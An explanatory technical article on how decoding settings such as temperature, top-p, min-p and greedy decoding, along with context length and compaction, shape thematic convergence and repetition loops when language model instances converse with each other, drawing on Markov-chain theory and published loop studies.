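# How temperature, decoding settings and conversation length affect thematic convergence in model self-dialogue

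## How a free-running dialogue is generated and which settings can be changed

In a free-running dialogue, language models reply to each other with no human input after the opening prompt. In such conversations, pairs of Claude Opus 4 instances, Anthropic's 2025 model, drifted from philosophy and consciousness into long exchanges of gratitude. When the conversations continued, many of the later turns were empty, and occasionally one contained only a candle emoji.

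The account comes from *Claude Finds God*, an interview in which two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, discuss their experiments. Fish had tried to steer the models as little as possible and had expected such an ending to need far more prompting. Researchers call this kind of pattern an attractor, meaning behaviour that conversations tend to enter from different starting points and then stay in. But even an experimenter who tries not to steer has to decide how random each word choice is, when the conversation stops and what happens to old text, and any of these decisions could shape where the conversation ends up.

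### The loop

A language model receives a text and returns a continuation. It keeps nothing between requests, so a small program has to store the transcript of the conversation and send it back each time.

The program begins by sending model A a seed prompt, which is the opening message or instruction. Chat models work with labelled messages, where "user" marks whoever is addressing the model and "assistant" marks the model's own words. The program copies A's first reply, an assistant message, into model B's transcript under the label "user", and B answers it as it would answer a person. The program then adds B's answer to A's transcript as a user message, and A replies. This relabelling is called the role swap. The two transcripts contain the same conversation with the labels reversed, and each model acts as an assistant to a very agreeable user.

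Recent models require the swap. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists an error for any request that does not end with a user message. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models also accept a transcript that ends in the model's own unfinished message, so an experimenter can have one model continue the transcript without the swap.

The program sends the whole transcript back to the model each time, so the fortieth message depends on the thirty-nine before it. Bowman thinks the Claude conversations reached their strange endings in roughly this way, with a slight tendency towards warmth and curiosity from training compounding about fifty times.

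The transcript also gets longer with every reply until it fills the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account when it writes the next token (a word or piece of a word). At 300 tokens a message, a window of 8,000 tokens is full after about 26 messages, while the one-million-token window of a current Claude model would hold more than 3,000. After that, the program must drop the oldest text (truncation) or replace it with a shorter account (summarization, or compaction). Compaction can start well before that. *Create a Message*, a reference page for Anthropic's programming interface (API), lists a default trigger of 150,000 input tokens for the compaction option, which is 500 messages at the same rate.

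Studies measure conversation length in turns or rounds. A turn is one message from one model, and a round is a cycle in which every model takes one turn. Thirty rounds therefore produce 60 turns with two models and 150 with five. To interpret a figure such as "convergence by step 30", the reader needs to know whether a step is a turn or a round and how many models took part.

Whether the model reasons before replying is another setting, and it is easy to overlook. Many current models write out their reasoning before the visible reply, and a dialogue program normally passes only the visible reply to the partner. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, this reasoning can't be switched off on Claude Opus 5.5. An experimenter who compares it with an older model that ran without reasoning is therefore changing both the model and the use of reasoning.

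The same model complicates experiments on memory. The API checks whether anything earlier in the conversation has changed since the model produced a block of reasoning, and it may return an error if something has. Cutting old turns counts as a change. Sending back only the visible text should avoid the error, since there is no reasoning block to check, but the model then loses its earlier reasoning.

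### Temperature, top-p and token entropy

For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, z, known as a logit. The software divides each score by the temperature T and turns the results into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i / T). The software draws one token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. At T = 1, dividing by T changes nothing, so the draw follows the model's own probabilities. For any other value of T, the probabilities can be calculated by raising each T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

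For example, three candidate tokens might have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and the squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.54, gives 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019. At T = 2 the power is one half, and the square roots are 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316, which add up to 1.600.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.907 | 0.700 | 0.523 |
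| Token B | 0.074 | 0.200 | 0.279 |
| Token C | 0.019 | 0.100 | 0.198 |
| Tokens that top-p 0.9 keeps | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Token entropy before top-p, in bits | 0.51 | 1.16 | 1.47 |

Temperature changes the odds but not the ranking. A is 49 times as likely as C at T = 0.5, 7 times at T = 1 and about 2.6 times at T = 2. These differences compound over a whole message. If a model faced this same choice twenty times in a row, it would pick A every time in about one message out of 7 at T = 0.5, one out of 1,250 at T = 1 and one out of 430,000 at T = 2.

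The University of New Mexico's *The temperature parameter* (2026) demonstrates the effect of temperature by asking a small model, Qwen3 14B, for an unconventional cat name. Three attempts at T = 0.2 gave three versions of "Sir Whiskerflame", while three at T = 1.4 gave SpaghettiOs, Zorblax and Sir Whiskerclaw of the Moonlit Mews.

Most software also cuts off unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, A and B together reach 0.9, so C drops out and the remaining probabilities rescale to 0.778 and 0.222. At T = 0.5, A alone passes 0.9, so it is always chosen. At T = 2, A and B reach only 0.802, so all three stay in. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's.

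These results assume that the software applies temperature first and the cut second. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three widely used programs for running models, HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang, use that order by default, while Llama.cpp uses the reverse. With the cut first, top-p 0.9 would keep A and B at every temperature in the example. The difference is much larger with a full vocabulary. At one step of a story by Llama-3.1-8B, with temperature applied first, top-p 0.9 kept 4 tokens at T = 1 and 51,845 at T = 2. Two laboratories that both report "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" could therefore have run quite different experiments if their software applies the steps in different orders.

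Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely (1.58 bits for three tokens). Raising the temperature raises entropy, as the last row of the table shows. But entropy also depends on the model and on the text so far, which keeps changing in a dialogue. Roush and colleagues measured entropy in a task where models had to find a value hidden in a novel. The entropy of the first answer token rose from 0.02 nats with texts of 8,000 tokens to 0.37 nats with texts of one million (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Retrieval is very different from open conversation, and a repetitive transcript may well lower entropy instead. In either case, a fixed temperature does not guarantee a fixed amount of randomness throughout a dialogue.

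### Why temperature 0 does not repeat exactly

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Anthropic's API reference states that results will not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0, although in theory greedy decoding gives the same text for the same prompt every time, and introductory guides often describe it that way.

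Anthropic does not give a cause there, but rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic is a sufficient one. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the last digit of the sum. In standard double precision, adding 0.3 to the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. A server processes many customers' requests together, and how it groups them can change the order of the additions used to compute each logit. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is ranked most likely.

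Variation that may alter only one word in a single answer matters more in a free-running dialogue, because that word enters both transcripts and every later message responds to it. An experimenter working at temperature 0 on a commercial server therefore still needs several runs, since the same settings can produce different transcripts.

### Three outcomes that go by the name of convergence

The plainest case is a verbatim loop, in which the same words recur turn after turn, as when both models write "Thank you, my friend. Goodbye." in every message until the program stops. A computer can detect it by matching strings. Roush and colleagues, who study long single texts, say that a text has a terminal loop if, from some point on, repeated 32-token sequences make up at least half of the tokens in at least 80% of its 1,000-token windows. The thresholds are arbitrary, but a definition like this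 doesn't depend on a reader's impressions.

Thematic convergence is movement towards the same subjects or attitudes in different words. For example, one conversation might start from gardening and another from tax law, but by the twentieth turn both are about whether an AI can be conscious. Fish saw something close to this in conversations that followed much the same path but differed in flavour and exact endpoints. String matching would miss this kind of convergence, so detecting it takes a human reader, a model that labels topics, or a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Each can find themes that the others miss.

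Conversations can also come to share a style or form. For example, a pair of models discussing music and another pair discussing grief both end in one-line mantras with spiral emojis. The conversations may still differ in subject, or have hardly any subject left.

The three outcomes overlap in practice. A run of empty messages is a shared form, but a string-matching program would also count it as a verbatim loop. A conversation may also settle on a theme long before its wording starts to repeat. Distinguishing the outcomes matters most when studying temperature. Sampling that keeps picking the likeliest tokens can produce repetition by itself, and this low-entropy decoding effect should fade when sampling becomes more random. The effect is an obvious possible explanation for a verbatim loop, but a much less obvious one for two conversations that reach the same subject in different words.

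### Who can still change these settings

The direct way to test temperature's effect on convergence is to run the same dialogue at several temperatures. The best-known example of convergence arose in Claude models, whose temperature ranges from 0.0 to 1.0 and defaults to 1.0. Experimenters outside Anthropic could therefore make Claude's sampling less random than usual, but could not flatten the probabilities beyond the model's own.

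Newer Claude models give developers less control over sampling settings. Anthropic's *Release Notes* state that Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, lets a request set temperature or top-p but not both. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Haiku 4.5 has the same rule. Later models removed this control altogether. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as unsupported on Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *Migration guide* specifies an error for any value other than the default. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also returns an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* instructs developers to leave out all three parameters and guide the model through the prompt. Prompting can't replace these settings in an experiment on convergence, because a new prompt can change the subject of the conversation as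 well as its randomness.

Some older models can still be tested this way. The November 3, 2026 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* still refers to requests that set non-default values on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts them too, but Anthropic plans to retire it from its own API on November 30, 2026. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August, although researchers can apply for continued access. Anthropic's page *Model deprecations* explains that Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they host, so a model retired from Anthropic's API may still be available elsewhere. Anthropic lists Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation as Claude Opus 4, as retired on its own API but available through both companies. Since August 2026, the standard methods for sending messages in Anthropic's Python library have had no temperature, top-p or top-k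 parameters.

According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, requests that set sampling parameters such as temperature succeed instead of returning an error, but the parameters have no effect. An experimenter who ran Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 would therefore get three samples from the same setting. The results would look alike, but they would not show that temperature makes no difference to where the conversation goes. Experimenters can check for this problem before the main runs by sending one short open request, such as the one for a cat name, twenty times at the lowest setting and twenty times at the highest. If the answers vary as much in the first batch as in the second, the parameter is probably not reaching the model.

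Full control requires open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained network so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Roush and colleagues worked with 29 of them, from 1 to 122 billion parameters, and in one comparison ran eight models at seven temperatures between 0.7 and 3.0. They could log how many tokens remained after truncation at each step, and they could prevent a model from ending its text. Claude customers cannot prevent the model from ending its text or set the temperature above 1. However, results from open-weight models may not apply to Claude. If a theme persists across temperatures in Llama or Qwen, it is less likely to be a decoding artefact in Claude too, but differences in training could still produce a different result.

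## What probability theory predicts about the long run

A free-running dialogue is a random process, because each reply depends on the transcript so far and on chance. Probability theory has general results about where such processes spend their time in the long run and how quickly they get there. Temperature affects both, and the same change in temperature can make a conversation less likely to leave a theme but slower to reach it.

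### A language model as a Markov chain

A Markov chain moves between states at random, and the probabilities of its next move depend only on its current state. In a simple board game, for example, the next square depends on the current square and the dice, regardless of how the piece got there. Each reply in a conversation depends on everything before it, so in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) treat the whole text in the context window as the state. The model has no other input, so this state alone determines the probabilities of the next token.

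Zekri and colleagues consider a model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens. Each step adds one token, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. With a vocabulary of 0 and 1 and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts of one to three tokens. Each has only two possible successors, so 011 can become 110 or 111. A real model also has a finite number of possible texts, but that number is enormous. Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at about 10^9632, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training data.

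A dialogue between two models fits the same scheme if the state also records whose turn it is. The models and their settings have to stay the same throughout.

### The stationary distribution and the mixing time

A stationary distribution gives each state a share of the time, and these shares stay the same after another step. Zekri and colleagues prove that their chain has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from every starting text. The proof requires a finite vocabulary, a finite window and a positive probability for every token after every text. The temperature formula meets the last condition at any temperature above 0, because an exponential is never zero.

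Under these conditions the model could, in principle, write any full window of text after any other in K steps, one token at a time, so it can't get permanently stuck in one group of full windows. A window filled with a single repeated token can also follow itself, which rules out a fixed cycle in which some texts appear only at even-numbered steps. Texts shorter than the window have a long-run share of zero, since a full window never becomes short again.

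The seed prompt therefore eventually stops affecting the dialogue, provided it drops out of the context window. If the program keeps a system prompt in place permanently, each system prompt has its own stationary distribution.

A process can converge to a stationary distribution without converging on a theme. A series of fair coin tosses reaches its stationary distribution after one toss, but it never settles on heads. Whether the long run favours a few themes depends on the model. Zekri and colleagues' theorem gives every full window of text a positive probability in the stationary distribution, so the process keeps moving among them. Their suggestion that reaching this distribution should send a model into a deterministic loop of repetitions therefore doesn't follow from the theorem. A particular model's stationary distribution may still put most of its probability on repetitive texts,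 but only measurements of that model can establish this.

The mixing time is the number of steps a process needs before its starting point no longer matters much. Zekri and colleagues prove a limit on how far the chain can still be from its stationary distribution after n tokens, for n of at least K:

|P(text j after n tokens) − π_j| ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

Here π_j is the long-run share of text j, and ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows the model has written. The quantity ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, which raises ε and speeds up the guaranteed convergence.

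To illustrate the effect, Zekri and colleagues trained a very small GPT-like model, with 14 states, on a sequence of 40 binary digits. They extracted all its transition probabilities and rescaled them for different temperatures. The chain reached its stationary distribution after 30 steps at T = 2 and after 300 at T = 1, but at T = 0.2 it had not reached it after a million steps. The evidence on temperature and mixing comes from this small model, because their experiments with Llama, Mistral and Gemma tested how well the models infer transition probabilities from examples in a prompt.

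For a full-sized model, the bound gives no usable run length. The probabilities of reaching the various full windows add up to 1, so the smallest, ε, can't exceed 1 divided by the number of windows. For GPT-3, ε is therefore smaller than 10^−9600, and the bound guarantees almost nothing until the model has written more than 10^9600 windows of text. Zekri and colleagues plot convergence curves for three large models using ε = 10^−6, which is far too large for any model with a realistic window. Actual convergence may be much faster than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show how much faster. It also doesn't apply until the window is full, and thirty turns may fill less than 1% of a large window.

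### Cycles at temperature 0

Greedy decoding removes randomness, so the theorem no longer applies. A deterministic process with finitely many states must eventually return to a state it has already visited, and it then repeats the same cycle forever.

Under the rule behind the 40-digit sequence, for example, the next digit is 0 if the last three digits add up to an even number and 1 if they add up to an odd number. Starting from 000, the rule produces zeros forever, and from 111 it produces ones. Starting from 010, it alternates between 0 and 1, and 001 leads to the repeating pattern 0011. The starting digits determine which cycle the process enters, and it never leaves that cycle. At temperature 0, two seed prompts can therefore lead to permanently different conversations, even if they would have the same long-run distribution at any temperature above 0.

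The cycle may be very long. If greedy decoding jumped between windows like a randomly chosen function, the first repeat would typically take about the square root of the number of states, which for GPT-3 is still a number with thousands of digits. This argument can't explain a greedy dialogue that falls into a verbatim loop after twenty turns, because the transcript is still growing at that point and no state has recurred. The loop must come from the model, perhaps from a tendency to copy recent text. Rounding differences on commercial servers could also break a cycle.

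### A toy chain with two themes

A much smaller chain makes it possible to calculate the effect of temperature over a realistic number of turns. Suppose that a conversation is always in one of two states, open talk or theme B, and that it begins in open talk. At T = 1, the chance per turn of moving from open talk to B is a = 0.10, and the chance of leaving B is b = 0.01. The share of conversations in B after n turns is then

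a / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^n]

The first factor is B's long-run share, 0.10 / 0.11, or 91%. The second describes how B's share approaches that value. The remaining gap shrinks to 89% of its previous size each turn, since 1 − a − b = 0.89. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls this multiplier the mixing rate, and a smaller value means faster mixing. After 30 turns, B's share is 88%.

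Now suppose that temperature acted directly on the choice between staying and moving, squaring the two probabilities at T = 0.5 and taking their square roots at T = 2, as it does for tokens.

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per turn of entering B | 1.2% | 10% | 25% |
| Chance per turn of leaving B | 0.01% | 1% | 9.1% |
| Average wait before entering B, in turns | 82 | 10 | 4 |
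| Average stay in B, in turns | 9,802 | 100 | 11 |
| Share in B after 30 turns | 31% | 88% | 73% |
| Share in B after 300 turns | 97% | 91% | 73% |
| Long-run share in B | 99% | 91% | 73% |

Lowering the temperature increases the share of conversations that are on theme B in the long run, but they take longer to get there. The share at T = 0.5 overtakes the share at T = 1 at about turn 200, and after 300 turns it is the highest of all the temperatures. An experimenter who stopped after 30 turns would wrongly conclude that T = 0.5 protects conversations from theme B.

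At T = 0, the toy conversation never reaches B, because staying in open talk is always the more likely choice. But as the temperature falls towards 0, B's long-run share approaches 100%. Sampling at a very low temperature and greedy decoding can therefore have opposite long-run outcomes, though runs of practical length would look much the same under both.

These results depend on the chosen probabilities. Cooling delays arrival at B because, at each turn, entering B is less likely than staying out. If the probability of entering were 0.60, cooling would raise it to 0.69 and speed up arrival. Cooling makes B more dominant in the long run because leaving B is less likely than entering it. Swapping those two probabilities would reverse this long-run effect.

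### From themes back to tokens

Temperature acts on tokens, and a theme can begin with many tokens. Suppose the next message can open with any of 71 tokens. One has a probability of 0.30 and continues the open talk, while the other 70 have a probability of 0.01 each and all lead to theme B. At T = 1, the conversation has a 70% chance of moving to B. Under the toy model's rule, T = 0.5 would raise this to 84%. But T = 0.5 squares each token's probability separately, so the likely token gets 0.09 and the other 70 together get 0.007. After rescaling, the chance of moving to B is 7%. The toy model's rule can get even the direction of the effect wrong, so an experimenter has to estimate the chances of entering and leaving a theme separately at each temperature.

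Top-p and other rules that cut off unlikely tokens set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks a condition of the theorem. *Additive Multi-Step Markov Chains and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Usatenko, Melnyk and Pritula, 2026) uses a similar condition for binary sequences. If all the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, the starting state eventually stops affecting the chain. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a chain with some zero probabilities may still have a single long-run distribution, or it may split into separate regions with no path between them.

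The toy model shows how sensitive the outcome can be to the top-p cut-off. If top-p were applied to its choices at T = 1, a value of 0.9 would keep only the likelier option in each state, so a conversation starting in open talk would never reach B. A value of 0.95 would keep both options in open talk but remove the exit from B. Every conversation would then eventually enter B, 96% of them within 30 turns, and stay there.

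Even at a constant temperature, a two-state chain leaves out a lot. For example, the chance of leaving a theme might fall the longer the conversation stays on it, as the transcript fills with related material. Still, some evidence suggests that simple chains can describe conversations well. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) models whether two conversing models agree or disagree at each turn. A chain based only on the current state closely predicted the probability of agreement, and adding the previous state made little difference. A baseline with a constant probability had nearly twice the average error. However, agreement is much simpler than theme, and the chance of changing theme may depend more on earlier turns.

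*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) uses a similar two-state chain and estimates its probabilities by counting transitions between turns with and without a given behaviour. If the current state had no influence, the behaviour would be equally likely to follow either kind of turn. In the toy model, the probability of B at the next turn is 0.99 after B and 0.10 after open talk. The difference, 0.89, is the same mixing rate as before.

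Counting departures from B gives a poor estimate of the chance of leaving when departures are rare. Twenty toy conversations of 30 turns at T = 1 would contain only about four departures on average. Yet B's long-run share depends heavily on the chance of leaving, and would be 95% if that chance were 0.005 and 83% if it were 0.02.

### Metastability

The average stay in B at T = 1 is 100 turns, so most short experiments would end before a conversation left. This is metastability, in which a process stays in one region for a long time before a rare exit. It is a more realistic picture of an attractor than a permanent endpoint or a process whose past soon stops affecting it. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes such a process with a "meta-chain", which tracks only the moves between clusters of states. The two-theme toy model is a meta-chain that groups all possible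 conversations into two clusters.

Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, studied metastability in BERT and RoBERTa, models that predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. At each step, a program hides one randomly chosen token in a text of fixed length and lets the model replace it. The paper proves a result about regions of text where every change that leads out must replace the model's top-scoring token with one that scores at least Δ lower. In such a region, the chance of leaving in one step is at most

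V × exp(−Δ / T)

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a margin of Δ = 20, the chance of leaving the trap is at most about 1 in 16,000 per step at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it is at most 1 in 8 trillion. At T = 2 the formula gives a number above 1, so it places no limit on the chance. A trap that is practically permanent at one temperature can therefore be brief at another.

The experiments are consistent with this. Over 10,000 steps, BERT turned a sentence about a night train into a police report, staying in some regions for hundreds or thousands of steps. Sana and colleagues also ran pairs of RoBERTa texts from different starting passages, using the same random choices for both, and measured how long each pair took to become identical. At low temperatures, the pairs usually remained different after 10,000 steps. They began to become identical quickly at temperatures of about 1.5 to 2, with longer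 texts needing higher temperatures.

One of the traps was the set of 100-token texts with at least 90 exclamation marks. Sana and colleagues tested 200 texts at the edge of this region, and for every text, the next step added exclamation marks on average, at both T = 1 and T = 0.5. Repetition can therefore sustain itself even when sampling follows the model's own probabilities. At T = 1, BERT texts that began as ordinary passages still moved away from their original meaning fairly quickly, so a process can lose its original subject long before it could escape from every possible trap.

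These numbers don't transfer to dialogue, because BERT can overwrite any word at any step, whereas a conversation only adds text. Earlier messages continue to influence the model until they leave the context window, which could make a theme harder to escape. The theory's condition for fast mixing is also stricter than necessary even for BERT. It requires a temperature above 10, but the experiments found fast mixing at much lower temperatures.

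Some evidence from newer models supports describing their behaviour in terms of broad regions. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) reports that agents built on language models often behave like a physical system in equilibrium when their outputs are grouped into coarse states. In such a system, transitions between any two states are equally frequent in both directions over the long run, and each state has a "potential", comparable to height in a landscape. In a word-generation task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to move towards states with lower potential. Open conversation has no fixed task, and the potentials of its states may change as the transcript grows.

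Metastability also limits what an experimenter can infer from a conversation that stays on one theme. In the toy model at T = 1, a conversation that has just entered B has an 82% chance of remaining there for the next 20 turns. A theme that persists to the end of a short run may be permanent or may have a long average stay, and the experimenter needs longer runs to tell the difference.

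## What decoding settings do to a single output

How likely a conversation is to enter or leave a theme depends on the model, so these probabilities have to be measured. In the simplest experiments, a model with no conversation partner writes one long text or answers the same question many times. Long texts often become repetitive, and separate answers often resemble each other. More random sampling strongly affects the repetition but has much less effect on what the separate answers are about.

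### Why a repeated sentence tends to come back

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) brought wide attention to repetition in machine-written text. Holtzman and colleagues showed that low-temperature sampling and beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability, can both produce generic, repetitive text. They also introduced nucleus sampling and observed that repetition made further repetition more likely.

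In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this feedback in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, where only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. Under greedy decoding, the model wrote a sentence about a lunar crater's location and then repeated it over and over.

To find out why, Xu and colleagues fed the model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. In the text "I love oranges. I love", for example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after the second "I love" with its probability after the first. A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. Further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off. The effect occurred even with sentences made of random words, but it was stronger for sentences with a higher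 initial probability.

Greedy decoding tends to write likely sentences, which are most prone to this self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps because it produces less likely sentences and because a random draw sometimes picks a token other than the repeated one. The second effect weakens as a loop continues, since repetition raises the probability of the repeated tokens. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.9 of being repeated, sampling at T = 1 reproduces the whole sentence 12% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it does so 82% of the time. Greedy decoding repeats the sentence every time in both cases. A two-state chain with constant probabilities can't represent this decline in the chance of leaving a verbatim loop.

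Repetition loops still cause problems in production systems. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a program that used greedy decoding to explain the code of financial software. Between 75% and 80% of its batch runs stalled because the model repeated itself until it reached the token limit. Beam search, which is no more random than greedy decoding, removed the loops, but only when the search stopped as soon as it had five complete candidates. Without that setting, 60% of runs still had loops.

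This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that beam search produces repetitive text. One possible reason is that an explanation of code has a natural end, so beam search has a finished candidate to choose, whereas an open-ended story may have no natural end. A free-running dialogue has no natural end either, although each message in it does.

### Loops in reasoning models

Models that reason before they answer often loop as well. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight models 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times.

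| Model | Responses that loop at T = 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping decreased in all nine models as the temperature rose, but the exact shares depend on how looping is defined. QwQ-32B's share rises from 4% to 49% under a looser definition that requires ten repeats of a ten-piece sequence. Nearly all the additional cases that Pipis and colleagues inspected were harmless, such as a formula that recurs in a calculation. Greetings and sign-offs can inflate counts of verbatim loops in dialogues in the same way.

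The two OpenThinker3 models learned from text written by QwQ-32B. If they had learned its probabilities perfectly, they would loop no more often than QwQ-32B does, yet the smaller one loops in 30% of responses. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. They tested this idea by training small models from scratch to find a path through a graph.

In this graph, a start point leads to a junction with five paths, and only one path reaches the goal. The training examples are walks that, at each step, move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding from a perfect learner would always move forward. But the correct path at the junction is hard to learn. A model that can't tell the five paths apart spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each path 0.14. The return to the start, at 0.3, is then the most likely single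 move, so greedy decoding goes back and forth between the start and the junction.

Under the temperature formula, such a model's chance of leaving the junction by one of the five paths is 0% at T = 0, 10% at T = 0.2, 52% at T = 0.5 and 70% at T = 1. A higher temperature ends the loop but doesn't improve the model's choice of path, since only one departure in five takes the correct path at every temperature above 0.

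The trained models, with about 85 million parameters, behaved similarly. With greedy decoding, they reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, well below the 20% expected from guessing. Sampling raised this to about 20%. Pipis and colleagues then trained a model on walks that sometimes went down a wrong path and came back. At T = 1, this model reached the goal in 72% of cases, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

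In a variant of the task, each training walk took one of the five paths at random, so the model only had to learn five equal probabilities. It made small errors in these probabilities, and the errors persisted within a walk. The same path had the highest probability on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to the same dead ends and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. Sampling raised this to about 99%, and at T = 1 the walks were as short as the training walks. Raising the temperature thus works well against small learning errors, but Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap for large ones. Training on walks that favoured unvisited paths also eliminated the greedy loops, so a model doesn't have to loop at T = 0.

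The small models also reproduced self-reinforcement. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the probability of returning to the start of a loop rose towards 1 as the loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

The full-sized models are harder to analyse, but one case fits the first explanation. The smaller OpenThinker3 model got stuck on a problem about pairs of letters, repeatedly stating that the letters in each pair were in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from the point where the final loop began and asked GPT-5 which contained a useful insight. At T = 0.7, one of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of QwQ-32B's. At T = 1, the figures were 8 and 32. More randomness helped the student, but a large gap remained.

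Most of the models looped more on hard problems than on easy ones, but the two Phi-4 models did the opposite. They often found the answer and then repeatedly announced that they were about to present it. This may be the closest parallel to a conversation without a task, in which two models have said goodbye but must still produce another message.

Newer models still have this problem. In mathematics tests by Roush and colleagues, which included several Qwen3.5 models, 50% to 61% of the reasoning written under greedy decoding ended in a loop. A dialogue partner would not normally see such a loop, but it could use up the token limit and leave the partner with an empty or unfinished message.

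### Top-p, min-p and top-nσ at higher temperatures

Pipis and colleagues tested temperatures only up to 1. Roush and colleagues tested temperatures up to 2 by having ten open-weight models write 16,000 tokens of fiction without letting them end the text early. They compared several rules for excluding unlikely tokens, including top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Another language model graded sections of each text on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for top-p 0.9, min-p 0.1 and top-nσ with n = 1, with 80 texts per setting.

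| Rule | T | Median tokens kept per step | Texts ending in a loop | Grade for the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 1 | 2 | 95% | 5.2 |
| Top-p | 1.5 | 41,508 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Top-p | 2 | 89,581 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Min-p | 1 | 1 | 97% | 5.2 |
| Min-p | 1.5 | 3 | 64% | 5.3 |
| Min-p | 2 | 14 | 9% | 3.8 |
| Top-nσ | 1 | 1 | 100% | 5.2 |
| Top-nσ | 1.5 | 1 | 90% | 5.2 |
| Top-nσ | 2 | 1 | 71% | 5.1 |

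With top-p, the loops disappear at T = 2 because the text is incoherent from the start. A low loop rate therefore doesn't prove that the text is coherent, and experimenters who raise the temperature to remove loops also need to check for coherence.

Top-p lets in so many tokens because a language model's vocabulary contains a very large number of unlikely ones. Suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.45 each at T = 1, and another 100,000 tokens share the remaining 0.10, with one millionth each. Top-p 0.9 keeps only the two likely tokens. At T = 2, the software takes the square root of each probability before rescaling. This gives the two likely tokens weights of 0.67 each and each unlikely token a weight of 0.001. The unlikely tokens have a combined weight of 100, almost 99% of the total, so top-p must keep nearly 90,000 tokens to cover 90% of the probability. Min-p compares each token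 with the most likely one, and it still keeps only two because 0.001 is far less than a tenth of 0.67.

Top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because dividing all the logits by T scales the distances between them and their standard deviation equally. This keeps the text readable but also preserves many of the loops. At about half of all steps, top-nσ leaves only one token, so temperature has no effect and the result is the same as greedy decoding.

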